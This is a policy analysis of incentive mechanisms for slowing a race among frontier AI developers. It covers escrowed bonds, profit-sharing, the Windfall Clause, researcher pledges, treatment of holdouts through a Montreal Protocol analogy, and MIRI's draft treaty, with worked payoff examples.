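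But compensation also gives companies a financial reason to accuse each other. If a false accusation has a 5% chance of success and the bond is $60 billion, accusing an honest rival of a breach is worth $3 billion on average. Destroying the forfeited bond removes this reward, though a company could still gain from weakening its rival.

However, destroying a forfeited bond makes it easier for a violator to bribe a company that catches it. Suppose a company finds conclusive proof that its rival has been racing, and the custodian would destroy the rival's $60 billion bond if the proof came out. The rival could offer the company $20 billion to hide the proof, and both would be better off. If the company were entitled to the bond, it would refuse any offer below $60 billion.

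Accusers could also put down a deposit, which they would lose if the accusation failed. In the example, a deposit of about $3.2 billion would remove the expected gain from a false accusation, while an accusation with an even chance of success would still be worth more than $28 billion. Small companies might need help paying the deposit, or independent evaluators could bring the accusations instead.

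*Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes a system for governing AI agents that punishes verified harm by destroying the operator's bond and compensates the people harmed separately. An operator whose agent stays within authorised limits can lose no more than the bond, which gives it a reason to take part. A similar limit might attract AI developers, but the public would then bear any harm above the bond.

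### Setting up the escrow

In escrow, a third party holds a deposit and releases it under stated conditions. The developers have to choose what to deposit and who holds it.

| Asset | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cash or government bonds | Keeps a predictable value | Ties up the most money |
| The developer's own shares | May gain value as the company and the temptation grow | May lose value just when the company breaks the agreement |
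| AI chips | The developer can keep using them, and seizing them slows a racer | Lose value as better chips appear |
| A bank's or insurer's guarantee | Ties up less cash | The guarantor may dispute the claim or fail |

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss using chips as a deposit for a different promise, one the US government could make to reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The government could keep a large number of chips in a place it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. Patell and Guest call the idea speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to accept it today.

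The custodian must be able to resist a powerful depositor. Gerber and Wichardt suggest the World Bank as an example of a custodian for international agreements. Patell and Guest warn that a country with powerful AI might take its deposit back by force. They suggest that the custodian could destroy the deposit as soon as it sees a breach, so that the country would have to attack two targets at once. An AI company is more likely to use lawyers or political influence, so its custodian should have no contracts with it and should follow written instructions that leave it little discretion.

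A custodian also needs someone to tell it when a breach has happened. A smart contract, which is a program that holds money and releases it when coded conditions are met, could do part of this. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) applies the method to damage caused by AI agents. In a database experiment, the method substantially reduced the harm that went uncompensated. On a test network, it registered contracts, took bonds and sent disputes to outside services to decide. The paper leaves games with several parties for later work.

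A program could easily check whether a report arrived by midnight, but deciding whether a model was "significantly more capable" than the last one would be hard to automate. For that, the agreement could have evaluators establish the facts and a separate panel decide whether they amount to a breach.

If developers have to prove their own compliance, the panel will catch more racers, but it will also punish honest developers more often for losing a record. Suppose this rule raised a racer's chance of losing a 6-unit bond from 50% to 80%, and an honest developer's from 5% to 15%. No trust would then be necessary, but an honest developer's expected loss would rise from 0.3 units to 0.9. Giving developers a short period to supply missing records would reduce the number of wrongful penalties.

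### Release dates and top-ups

A developer that gets its deposit back on a fixed date can start racing the next day. Patell and Guest see the same problem for governments. One of their answers is to hold the deposit until well after the depositor reaches a particular level of AI capability, which would give others time to adjust. If the depositor can keep using chips while they are in escrow, the chips could stay there indefinitely.

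Regular renewals would also help. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that let their owners commit to a set of rules for a fixed period, with no way of withdrawing early. Each party could commit on condition that the other does, and renew some time before the old commitment expires. Bonds could follow the same schedule. If a two-year bond came up for renewal after 18 months, a developer that refused to renew would give its rivals six months' warning before its bond expired.

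The bond must grow with the temptation. Suppose the temptation starts at 2 units and doubles every year, while the expected penalty stays at 3 units because the bond is 6 units and the chance of losing it is 50%. After about seven months, the bond would no longer be enough. Patell and Guest warn that powerful AI could create so much wealth that a deposit that looks enormous today would become trivial. They suggest increasing the deposit over time, or depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical objects.

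An agreement could require developers to top up their bonds every quarter, using a formula they accept at the start. If they negotiated each increase instead, a developer planning to race could delay the talks. A missed top-up should trigger an immediate inspection, and the developer should lose part of its existing bond if it doesn't pay within a few weeks.

### Would a court let the custodian keep the money?

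American courts generally enforce a sum that the parties set in advance for a breach if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, but not if it is so large that it works as a penalty. English courts give the parties more room, refusing to enforce the sum only if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest in having the promise kept. If the money is in escrow, a racer that breaks its promise has to sue to get it back, but escrow doesn't make an invalid penalty valid.

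In the running example, a developer that holds back sees its payoff fall from 6 units to 0 when its rival races. A $60 billion bond paid to that developer matches its loss, so it would be easier to defend in court. But if a racer has only a 25% chance of losing its bond, the bond has to exceed $80 billion to remove the temptation to race. The extra $20 billion makes up for breaches that nobody proves, and a court might call it a penalty. A bond that the custodian destroys is harder to defend at any size, because it compensates nobody.

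The loss would be hard to estimate in a real dispute. That may help the developers, because courts allow more room when losses are hard to prove. The contract could also record how the parties arrived at the figure. But neither would help if the court found that the agreement itself broke antitrust law. A statute requiring the bond would deal with both problems.

### What mining bonds show

The US Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 is a precedent for such a statute. It requires coal companies to post a bond before they start digging. The bond has to cover what it would cost the regulator to restore the land if the company didn't. The regulator can release up to 60% of the bond after the company refills and reshapes the land, more after plants grow back, and the rest after the company has met its obligations for several years.

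The law also allowed some financially strong companies to guarantee their own cleanup without setting money aside. Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016 with more than $2 billion of these guarantees outstanding. An AI agreement that accepted a company's own promise, or relied entirely on its shares, would run the same risk that the company might be unable to pay.

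A bond can become too small if it isn't topped up. The minimum federal bond for an oil and gas lease stayed at $10,000 from 1960 until 2024, while inflation made cleaning up a well far more expensive. If the temptation to race grows as fast as AI companies have, an AI bond could become too small within months.

Mining bonds are easier to run than an AI bond would be. An inspector can see whether a company has filled a pit, and engineers can estimate the cost of filling it. A mining bond only has to cover repairs, while a bond against racing has to exceed what a company hopes to gain by winning, which is much harder to estimate.

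### A pledge by researchers

Researchers could use an assurance contract without waiting for their employers. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, asks them to promise to stop making AI models more capable for at least K months if at least N employees of each frontier laboratory make the same promise. It does not specify N or K. Signers could take leave, walk out or insist on doing only safety work.

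The proposal draws on a moratorium in biology, in which researchers agreed to stop work on "mirror life" because they could not rule out a catastrophe. It would begin by surveying AI researchers on which version of the pledge, if any, they would sign. A website would then verify where each signer worked and publish the number of signers at each company without naming the company. It would reveal the signers' names only if the pledge took effect.

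The initial list of companies is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. All seven must reach the threshold, so researchers at any one company could prevent the pledge from taking effect. If each company had an independent 80% chance of reaching the threshold, the pledge would have a 21% chance of taking effect.

The author has not found a way to confirm a work email address without some risk of the employer finding out. The survey would probably need approval from a research ethics board, and therefore a university or similar partner. Signers could lose their jobs, and those in the United States on a work visa such as an H-1B would then have 60 days to find another sponsor. Researchers in China might face government scrutiny and consequences beyond losing their jobs.

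A walkout might also slow development less than its organisers hope. One commenter on the proposal suggested that progress may depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The author replied that companies still need their researchers, but agreed that time may be running out for a walkout to have a major effect.

The pledge makes signing safer because nobody has to act until enough others have agreed, but it does much less to make people keep their word. On the day it took effect, each signer would face the full risk of losing their job if they kept the pledge, and no financial penalty if they went to work as usual.

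A fund could lower the cost of keeping the promise by replacing lost pay. If 100 researchers at each of the seven companies lost $150,000 each over three months, the fund would need $105 million, less than 0.2% of a $60 billion bond. The fund would not solve the visa problem, and some researchers would still refuse because they think their own work is safe.

The proposal would have some value even if the pledge never took effect. A large number of conditional signatures would show that many researchers were willing to make a sacrifice. A small number would be harder to interpret, because researchers who didn't sign might disagree with the pledge, fear their employers or doubt that others would join.

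### What nobody has tried in AI

As of December 2026, no frontier developer is known to have deposited money that it would lose by racing. No group of these companies has publicly adopted a pledge that takes effect once a set number of them sign, and no sponsor is known to have offered them a bonus for signing one. Anthropic's conditional statement in June came closest, but it had no threshold, start date or penalty. The case for all three tools therefore depends on theory, small experiments and examples from other industries.

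Companies could start with a promise that is easy to check. The six that signed the White House Accord have agreed to hire outside auditors by a fixed date. For the next deadline of this kind, each could deposit $100 million and get it back when an independent body confirmed it had kept its promise. The deposit would do almost nothing to deter a company that stood to gain $20 billion by breaking its word, but it would test the custodian, the rules for proving compliance and the release of the money before the stakes were high.

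The trial would be going badly if companies asked for extensions instead of forfeiting their deposits, or if the custodian returned money without checking the evidence. If it went well, the companies could move on to promises that are harder to keep, such as a waiting period before using a new model internally, and raise the deposit each time.

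## Sharing the gains so that losing the race costs less

A developer that races forfeits its bond. Developers could also agree to share what they earn, so that the winner keeps less and a developer that holds back still gets a share. Each would then gain less by racing and have less to fear from a rival that raced. But the best-known proposals would send the money to the public instead of to rivals, which would do much less to discourage racing.

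### Who gets the money

Suppose each developer in the running example gives half of its gains to the public, which halves all four payoffs. If the other developer holds back, racing brings 4 and restraint brings 3. If the other races, racing brings 1.5 and restraint brings 0. Racing is still the better choice in both cases, and would be for any share below 100%, because multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change which one is larger. But the temptation falls from 2 to 1, so a smaller penalty would remove it.

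Now suppose each developer pays a share, s, of its gains to its rival.

- If both hold back, each pays 6s and receives 6s, so each still gets 6.
- If both race, the payments also cancel, and each gets 3.
- If only one races, it keeps 8 − 8s and the other gets 8s.

If the other developer shows restraint, restraint is better than racing when 6 > 8 − 8s, or s > 25%. If the other developer races, restraint is better when 8s > 3, or s > 37.5%. Between those shares, the developers have a coordination problem with a trust threshold of 3 − 8s. Profit-sharing therefore works like an expected penalty of 8s, and each percentage point of s is equivalent to $0.8 billion of expected penalty.

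A government or foundation could instead pay a reward, R, to each developer that inspectors confirm has held back. As shown earlier, the reward has the same effect as a penalty for racing. R must exceed 2 units for a developer to gain more by holding back than by racing when its rival holds back (6 + R > 8), and 3 units for that to be true when its rival races as well. If a racer could fool the inspectors half the time, these minimums would double to 4 and 6.

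| Arrangement | Both restrain | Race alone | Restrain alone | Both race | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 6 | 8 | 0 | 3 | No amount is enough |
| 50% to the public | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1.5 | No amount is enough |
| 30% to the rival | 6 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 3 | Above 60% |
| 40% to the rival | 6 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 3 | None |
| Reward of 2.5 for restraint | 8.5 | 8 | 2.5 | 3 | Above 50% |

When two evenly matched developers both keep to the limit, sharing gains with each other costs them nothing on balance. A sponsor using rewards instead would have to pay them more than $40 billion in total. If the limit left the leader with 7 and the follower with 5, as in an earlier example, a 30% share would cost the leader $6 billion. This is another reason to settle the terms before anyone knows who will lead.

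With more developers, each usually has to share more of its gains. In the five-developer example from the last section, a lone outsider gets 8 and the four members get 4 each. If every developer divides a share s of its gains equally among the other four, the outsider ends up with 8 − 4s, so s has to exceed 50% to make full participation worthwhile. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) finds that players must share almost all their rewards in some games with many players, while other games need not become harder to resolve as the number of players grows. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) puts the limit on sharing at the point where each of n players keeps 1/n of its own reward, which gives everyone the same interest in the total.

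### When the first to deploy takes the prize

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan applies profit-sharing to two developers' decisions about whether to deploy AGI. The system is safe with probability π, in which case it is worth V. If it isn't safe, each developer loses D. Whoever deploys first pays a cost I, and the other gets a share S of the value.

- The leader gets (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I.
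- The follower gets SπV − (1 − π)D.

The leader and the follower have the same expected loss from a catastrophe, so that loss doesn't affect the choice between leading and following. Leading has the higher expected payoff once V exceeds I / (π(1 − 2S)). But the two developers together benefit from deployment only when V exceeds (I + 2(1 − π)D) / π.

Suppose deploying costs 1 and has an 80% chance of being safe, a safe deployment is worth V, and each developer would lose 10 in a catastrophe. Without sharing, each wants to deploy first once V passes 1.25, although deployment makes them jointly better off only when V is above 6.25. Giving the follower 40% of V raises the first threshold to 6.25. If each developer would lose 100 in a catastrophe, the follower's share has to be almost 49% for the two thresholds to match.

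Tan adds that the rush to be first disappears at 50%. But the follower then gets the same value as the leader without paying to deploy, so each developer would rather wait for the other, even when the system is safe. They could avoid this by sharing the cost too.

### The Windfall Clause

Tan suggests using a windfall clause to give the follower its share, but the original proposal would pay the public. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that a company promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits it later makes from AI. The money could support people who lose their jobs to automation and spread the benefits across borders. The portion donated would depend on the company's profit as a share of gross world product, the world's total economic output.

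| Profit as a share of world product | Range if world product is $120 trillion | Donation from profit in that range |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

In the numerical version of Tan's model, if half the leader's value went to the public and none to the follower, the threshold at which developers rush would rise from 1.25 to 2.5. This helps somewhat because the leader still bears the whole cost of deploying. But the public's share would have to be 80% to reach the safer threshold of 6.25.

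O'Keefe and colleagues want a signatory always to gain from earning more profit, so that it has less reason to evade the clause. This means that if the profits from each choice are certain, the choice that earns more before the donation also earns more after it, and the dilemma remains.

Rising rates could deter a gamble, however. Suppose a company that races alone has an even chance of gaining 16 units or nothing. If it had to give away half of any gain above 6, it would keep 11 after a win, and racing would bring it only 5.5 on average. The proposed rates are much too low to have this effect, since a company with an annual profit of $160 billion would owe only $0.4 billion.

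O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a tax might be better overall, but a clause needs only the consent of individual companies. Signing early is also cheap. They calculate that a company earning $5 trillion in 2060 would owe about $488 billion a year, in 2010 dollars. If it had only a 1% chance of earning that much, the promise would have cost it about $649 million in 2019. The company might readily sign at that price, then try to avoid paying when the money came due. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about accounting tricks, contractual loopholes and outright refusal.

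OpenAI's history gives some reason for that worry. The company initially capped investors' returns, and profits above the cap were to go to its non-profit. By early 2025 it was reportedly planning to move away from this model to attract investors, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025).

The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns part of the company instead and will get a larger stake if the company's valuation reaches a set milestone. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* announces an initial $25 billion commitment by the foundation, partly for health research. This is a substantial public share, but none of it goes to OpenAI's rivals. The foundation also becomes richer if OpenAI beats them, which wouldn't be true if it held equal stakes in all the leading developers.

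### Winners that will not or cannot share

A promise to pay a rival has the same weakness. If developers think a winner is only 50% likely to honour it, a lone racer expects to pay 4s instead of 8s. The minimum share needed to make mutual restraint an equilibrium then rises from 25% to 50%, and the minimum needed to make trust unnecessary rises from 37.5% to 75%.

Some of the prize may also be impossible to divide. Sam Altman has written that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things", as Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026) reports. Altman proposes sharing the technology broadly so that nobody holds the ring. If half of a lone racer's 8 units were power or prestige, the developers could share only the other half, and the minimum shares would again be 50% and 75%. If the winner also had only a 50% chance of handing over the promised share, even a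 100% share would not remove the temptation to race. Enmity, Armstrong and colleagues' term for how much a team minds a rival's victory, would raise the required share further.

A custodian could hold the rights to future profits from the start, so that sharing them would not depend on the winner handing them over later. This would make it harder for the winner to refuse to share, but it would not address the winner's power. It would also fail if a developer moved its most valuable work into a company outside the agreement, so inspectors should look for transfers of staff, chips or models to affiliates.

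### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-minded leader and help it instead. Keeping that promise would end a race but would not divide the winnings. OpenAI left the details to later agreements but suggested that a typical trigger would be the other project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

A developer that stops racing needs something in return. In the running example, it gets nothing if it stops while the leader races on, and 3 units if both race. Suppose it helps the leader instead, and their combined project no longer has to hurry and is worth 12 units, the total from mutual restraint. Any split that gives each developer more than a quarter of that value is then better for both than mutual racing, but the charter doesn't specify one.

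The promise could encourage a leader to race to the point where it takes effect, since OpenAI would then stop competing. The requirement that the leader be "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" should prevent this, but the charter names no independent judge, so OpenAI could decide that the leader didn't qualify.

The promise may also no longer stand. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, but *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published that April, leaves the promise out. Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before proceeding. Euronews interpreted the change as the end of the commitment to step aside. OpenAI has also revised its mission statement repeatedly, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). A rival would be unwise to rely on such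 a promise without a contract.

### Owning part of a rival

Developers could also share their gains by swapping stock. If each owned 30% of the other, their payoffs would match the 30% row in the table. Two companies worth $1 trillion each could swap $300 billion stakes without using any cash. The agreement would have to stop them from selling these stakes, because a developer planning to race would want to sell its stake in its rival first. Managers would also have to care about the stake as much as about their own company's profits.

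A one-way holding, such as Google's investment in Anthropic, helps less because it changes only the owner's incentives. In the running example, a developer that owned a share, x, of its rival would get 6 + 6x from mutual restraint and 8 from racing alone, so it would need to own more than a third of the rival to lose the temptation to race. The rival would still face the original dilemma, because giving up the same share of every payoff doesn't change which choice is best for it.

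An investor that owned 10% of both developers would get 1.2 units if both held back, 0.8 if one raced and 0.6 if both did. It would clearly benefit from restraint, but it would need enough influence over the developers to secure it. The Information's *Anthropic Hikes 2026 Revenue Forecast 20%* reported that Amazon, another investor in Anthropic, was in talks in December 2025 to put at least $10 billion into OpenAI at a valuation above $500 billion. At that valuation, $10 billion would buy less than 2% of OpenAI.

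Shared ownership weakens useful competition as well as the race. Suppose a price cut would earn a developer $1 billion and cost its rival $3 billion. If each owned 30% of the other, the developer would gain $0.7 billion from its own profits and lose $0.9 billion through its stake, so it would keep the price high. This is one reason an exchange of shares could face an antitrust challenge. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 30, 2026, argues that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power.

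Sharing can also discourage good work. A safe medical product might cost $1 billion to develop and bring in $1.5 billion. A developer that gave its rival 40% of the revenue would keep $0.9 billion and lose $0.1 billion. If it gave away 40% of the profit instead, it would gain $0.3 billion.

A joint project shares only the gains that developers put into it. If two developers each put a fraction, f, of their gains into an equally owned project, each effectively gives the other f/2. They would have to put in more than half of their gains to make restraint an equilibrium, and more than three-quarters to make trust unnecessary. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several proposals for international laboratories, including a Multinational AGI Consortium. The existing safety work that Kitson (2026) describes in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* is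 much narrower and gives none of the three companies a share of the others' profits.

### A matchmaker that charges for speed

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, builds on Tan's model but doesn't ask developers to share the final prize. A Pigouvian tax makes people pay for the harm they cause others. Kapelko's version, published in June, has three steps:

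1. An independent matchmaker arranges for two developers to share computing power, data or research findings, which makes both more valuable.
2. The deal also brings AGI closer, so the matchmaker charges a fee equal to the expected harm from the extra speed.
3. It spends the fee on alignment research, which makes AGI more likely to be safe.

In the model, the danger of reckless deployment disappears in a finite time if the research improves safety without speeding up capabilities. A larger flow of deals shortens that time, but less than proportionally. When the fund is the main source of safety progress, doubling the flow shortens it by only about 29%, and a developer might deploy before the danger is gone.

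Kapelko assumes that large developers would gain far more from a deal than they paid in fees. Whether they would depends on the size of the danger. Suppose a deal is worth $20 billion to the two developers together and raises the chance of catastrophe by 0.25 percentage points. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the fee is $2.5 billion and the deal is still attractive. If it would cost $10 trillion, the fee is $25 billion and there is no deal, so the public avoids the extra danger but the safety fund gets nothing.

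The research assumption may be harder to meet, because some work meant to make models safer also makes them more capable. Kapelko calculates a critical level of this leakage above which no number of deals lets safety catch up in time. In a stricter version of the model, any leakage eventually makes a very large flow of deals counterproductive. Kapelko proposes screening each grant for its link to general capabilities, but acknowledges that there is no accepted test for some kinds of research.

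A deal that doesn't depend on restraint also leaves the temptation to race unchanged, like the unconditional subsidy described earlier. Kapelko's matchmaker expels developers that arrange deals without it to avoid the fee, but not those that race. If it also expelled racers, and future deals were worth more than 2 units, the threat of expulsion could directly support a limit. Kapelko notes that government projects could still ignore it.

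### What countries would give in return

Dennis and colleagues describe three things that countries leading in AI could share: the resources for building it, access to finished systems, and money. They suggest that recipients might do several things in return:

- Join safety agreements and follow common standards.
- Invest less in their own race for advanced AI.
- Help enforce export controls and protect data and intellectual property.
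- Support the provider's position on AI governance and other diplomatic questions.

The second of these affects the race most directly. Suppose a country that is behind could spend $40 billion on a 20% chance of winning a $500 billion prize. Racing is worth $60 billion on average, so the country would do better to accept a promised benefit of $80 billion instead of racing. But if it thinks there is only a 50% chance that the provider will keep the promise, the offer is worth $40 billion and racing is better. Dennis and colleagues give a reason for such doubts. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the United Nations target for foreign aid.

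Sharing technology can make racing more attractive. If the benefits included chips and methods that raised the country's chance of winning to 30%, racing would be worth $110 billion, more than the $80 billion on offer. Dennis and colleagues warn that this could draw a lagging country into a race it would otherwise have avoided.

Giving a recipient remote access to chips is safer than delivering them, because the provider can monitor use and withdraw access after a breach. Money doesn't directly reveal any technology, but a recipient can spend it on racing. Regular payments that depend on inspections would limit how much the recipient could collect before doing so. If a recipient's training capacity grew faster than its agreed uses required, the benefits would probably be helping it race.

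The power to withdraw benefits can also be used to coerce. A country that relied on foreign AI for its public services might have to accept unrelated demands to keep it. An agreement could reduce this danger by listing the grounds for withdrawal and letting an independent body decide whether they apply. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) observes that competition between the United States and China strongly influences how AI's benefits spread, so rivalry may still limit what countries offer.

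Access to markets can also be a reward. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reviews one proposal under which certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. For a developer in the running example, certification would have to be worth more than $20 billion and depend on keeping to the limit.

### What anyone has adopted

Public shares and small aid programmes exist, but no frontier developer is known to have promised a rival enough of its gains to remove the temptation to race.

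| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | Effect on the temptation |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | No frontier developer is known to have signed one | Small, because the public gets the money |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | In place | Small, for the same reason |
| Stop-and-assist promise | In OpenAI's 2018 charter, missing from its 2026 principles | Unclear without terms or a judge |
| Large exchange of shares | None known between frontier developers | Could remove it |
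| Joint safety work | Under way at three developers | None from sharing profits |
| Matchmaker | Proposal | None unless it expels racers |
| International benefit sharing | Small programmes | Depends on the conditions |

One of the international programmes in Dennis and colleagues' report is a US partnership with a $100 million pledge, or 0.5% of the $20 billion temptation in the example. Rewards could start with benefits governments already control, such as public contracts and access to national computing centres. If these were worth $5 billion to a developer and depended on verified restraint, they would remove a quarter of the temptation. Penalties or a bond would have to cover the other $15 billion.

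## Bringing in other countries and dealing with those who stay out

An agreement with good inspectors, large bonds and a fair division of the gains can still fail because of a company or country that never signed it. The holdout is not subject to the agreement's penalties, and the members' restraint gives it time to catch up.

Suppose the two developers in the running example have an agreement, but a third developer outside it keeps racing. Let x be the probability that the outsider overtakes members that hold back, leaving them with nothing. Mutual restraint is then worth 6(1 − x) to each member. Assume a member that races stays ahead of the outsider and gets 8 − E, where E is the expected penalty.

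If the other members show restraint, a member does better by doing the same only when E is above 2 + 6x, so every ten percentage points of x add $6 billion to the penalty the agreement needs. A penalty of 3.5, which was enough to make trust unnecessary when there were only two developers, is too small to sustain mutual restraint once x passes 25%. Once x passes 50%, each member gets less than the 3 it would get if they all raced. A larger penalty might still hold them to the agreement, but they would be better off dissolving it.

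### How long a lead lasts

Members that are ahead can slow down for a while before x becomes a problem. If they move at a fraction v of full speed and outsiders move at a fraction u, the members' lead runs out after

lead / (u − v)

If members have a three-month lead and slow to half speed while outsiders continue at full pace, the outsiders catch up in 3 / (1 − 0.5) = 6 months. In that time, the outsiders make six months of progress and the members make three.

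The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are currently about three months behind the best closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the gap at 93 days on December 3, counting from when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the score of the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model.

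Other measures give longer leads. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found gaps of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

| Measure of the lead | Lead | Gone after, at half speed | Gone after, at three-quarters speed |
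|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Epoch AI, average for 2026 | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | 16 to 20 months | 32 to 40 months |
| Amodei's range | 6 to 12 months | 12 to 24 months | 24 to 48 months |

Raschka compares only models the public can use, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Chinese laboratories, too, may have private models better than the ones they have released. Members would have to agree on how to measure their lead before they slowed down, or they would argue about when to speed up again. If they had a three-month lead and agreed to end the slowdown when one month of it was left, they could work at half speed for four months.

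Outsiders could catch up faster by learning from the members' models, for instance by training on their outputs. If this let them move at 1.25 times the normal pace, a three-month lead would last only four months. But an outsider that advanced only by copying could never overtake the members. If it needed three months to reproduce each new model, it would stay three months behind however slowly the members went.

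Real outsiders probably both do their own research and copy the members. Suppose 70% of their pace comes from their own research and 30% from following the members. When the members slow to half speed, the outsiders slow to 85%, and the members' three-month lead lasts about eight and a half months. Nobody has measured the real proportions. In Raschka's figures, several leading open-weight models since 2024 have arrived two to six months behind, which fits copying but also fits good research with fewer chips. A slowdown by the members would provide evidence, because outsiders that had been copying would slow down too.

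Members could make copying harder by protecting their model weights and delaying releases. But customers who can't buy a new model from a member may buy one from an outsider. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term position of open models depends more on economics than on ability. An outsider that gained the members' customers could use the revenue to develop AI faster.

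### How the Montreal Protocol made staying out expensive

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed countries to phasing out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). A country that stayed out could have benefited from the protection while others paid for it, and attracted the factories that members were closing. Even so, every member of the United Nations had joined by 2009.

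The economist Scott Barrett explains why in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). He had found in earlier work that when countries have a lot to gain from cooperating, a treaty that relies on their self-interest tends to attract only a few members, because the others do better by free-riding. A treaty can attract more members by changing what a country gets if it stays out. The Montreal Protocol did this in three ways.

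- Minimum participation: the treaty took effect only after at least 11 countries, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it.
- Trade restrictions: members stopped trading the controlled chemicals with non-members, and later stopped importing some products that contained them.
- Payments: from 1990, a fund covered the extra costs that poorer countries took on by complying. It started with $160 million for three years, plus up to $80 million if large countries such as China and India joined. Both had joined by the end of 1992.

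Barrett argues that the trade restrictions turned the problem into a coordination game with a tipping point. If only a few countries belong, an outsider loses little by being unable to trade with them. Once most of its trading partners belong, it loses more by staying out than by joining.

The earlier example with five developers has the same feature. When four developers had signed, the fifth got 6 units by joining and 8 by staying out. Suppose the outsider loses 0.6 units for each member that refuses to trade with it. If all four refuse, the outsider gets 5.6 and would rather join. If only three refuse, it gets 6.2 and stays out.

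Members must also be willing to carry out the threat, even though refusing to trade loses them business. Barrett thinks the threat over CFCs was believable because production would otherwise have moved to non-members, so the restrictions protected members as well as punishing outsiders. Refusing to sell AI chips to a country that is racing also protects members, because it slows that country down.

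| Montreal Protocol | Possible AI counterpart | Where the comparison breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum participation | The limit takes effect when countries with most of the world's advanced chips have joined | The United States and China could each block it |
| Trade restrictions | Members deny outsiders chips, cloud computing and markets | Outsiders can make their own chips, and a military project needs no customers |
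| Payments | Members share AI services or monitored computing power | It is hard to price the loss of a chance to lead |

Chips are the closest counterpart, because few companies can make the best ones. Exclusion from markets would matter most to companies that sell abroad.

The ozone problem was easier in two other ways. First, the United States could expect to gain from making cuts alone. According to figures that Barrett cites, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the country $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits even if no other country made them. A developer in the running example, by contrast, falls from 3 to 0 by holding back alone. Second, a small country that kept making CFCs could do only limited damage, whereas a single outsider that built a dangerous superintelligence might undo everything the members had achieved.

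It is also hard to know how much each provision contributed. The trade restrictions and the fund made joining more attractive, but companies were also developing substitutes for CFCs, which made joining cheaper. Leading in AI has no equally profitable substitute.

### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superintelligence an extinction risk, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under this detailed proposal, the United States and China would lead an international coalition to stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing systems.

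The draft's main limits apply to training:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, members prohibit training.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, developers need approval and monitoring.
- Below 10²² operations, anyone can train freely.

The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Members would also have to move any group of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, together they would reach the lower limit in about two weeks and the upper one in four years. A hundred hidden groups of that size could reach the upper limit in two weeks if they could train together efficiently, so inspectors would have to look for connections between small sites as well as for large sites.

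Because better algorithms would weaken these limits, members would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. They propose monitoring it through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Inspectors would have physical access to chips until tamper-resistant monitoring was ready.

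An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would run the agreement. Other countries that joined would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that stayed out would face export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, and a country found working towards superintelligence could also face economic sanctions and visa bans. If these measures failed, members could act to disrupt that work.

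Scher and colleagues want every country covered because developers outside a pause could catch up. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause. If the United States and China paused together, without enforcement elsewhere, the next closest developer might take a couple of years. These estimates are for a complete stop. Slowing to half speed instead would double them if outsiders kept their pace.

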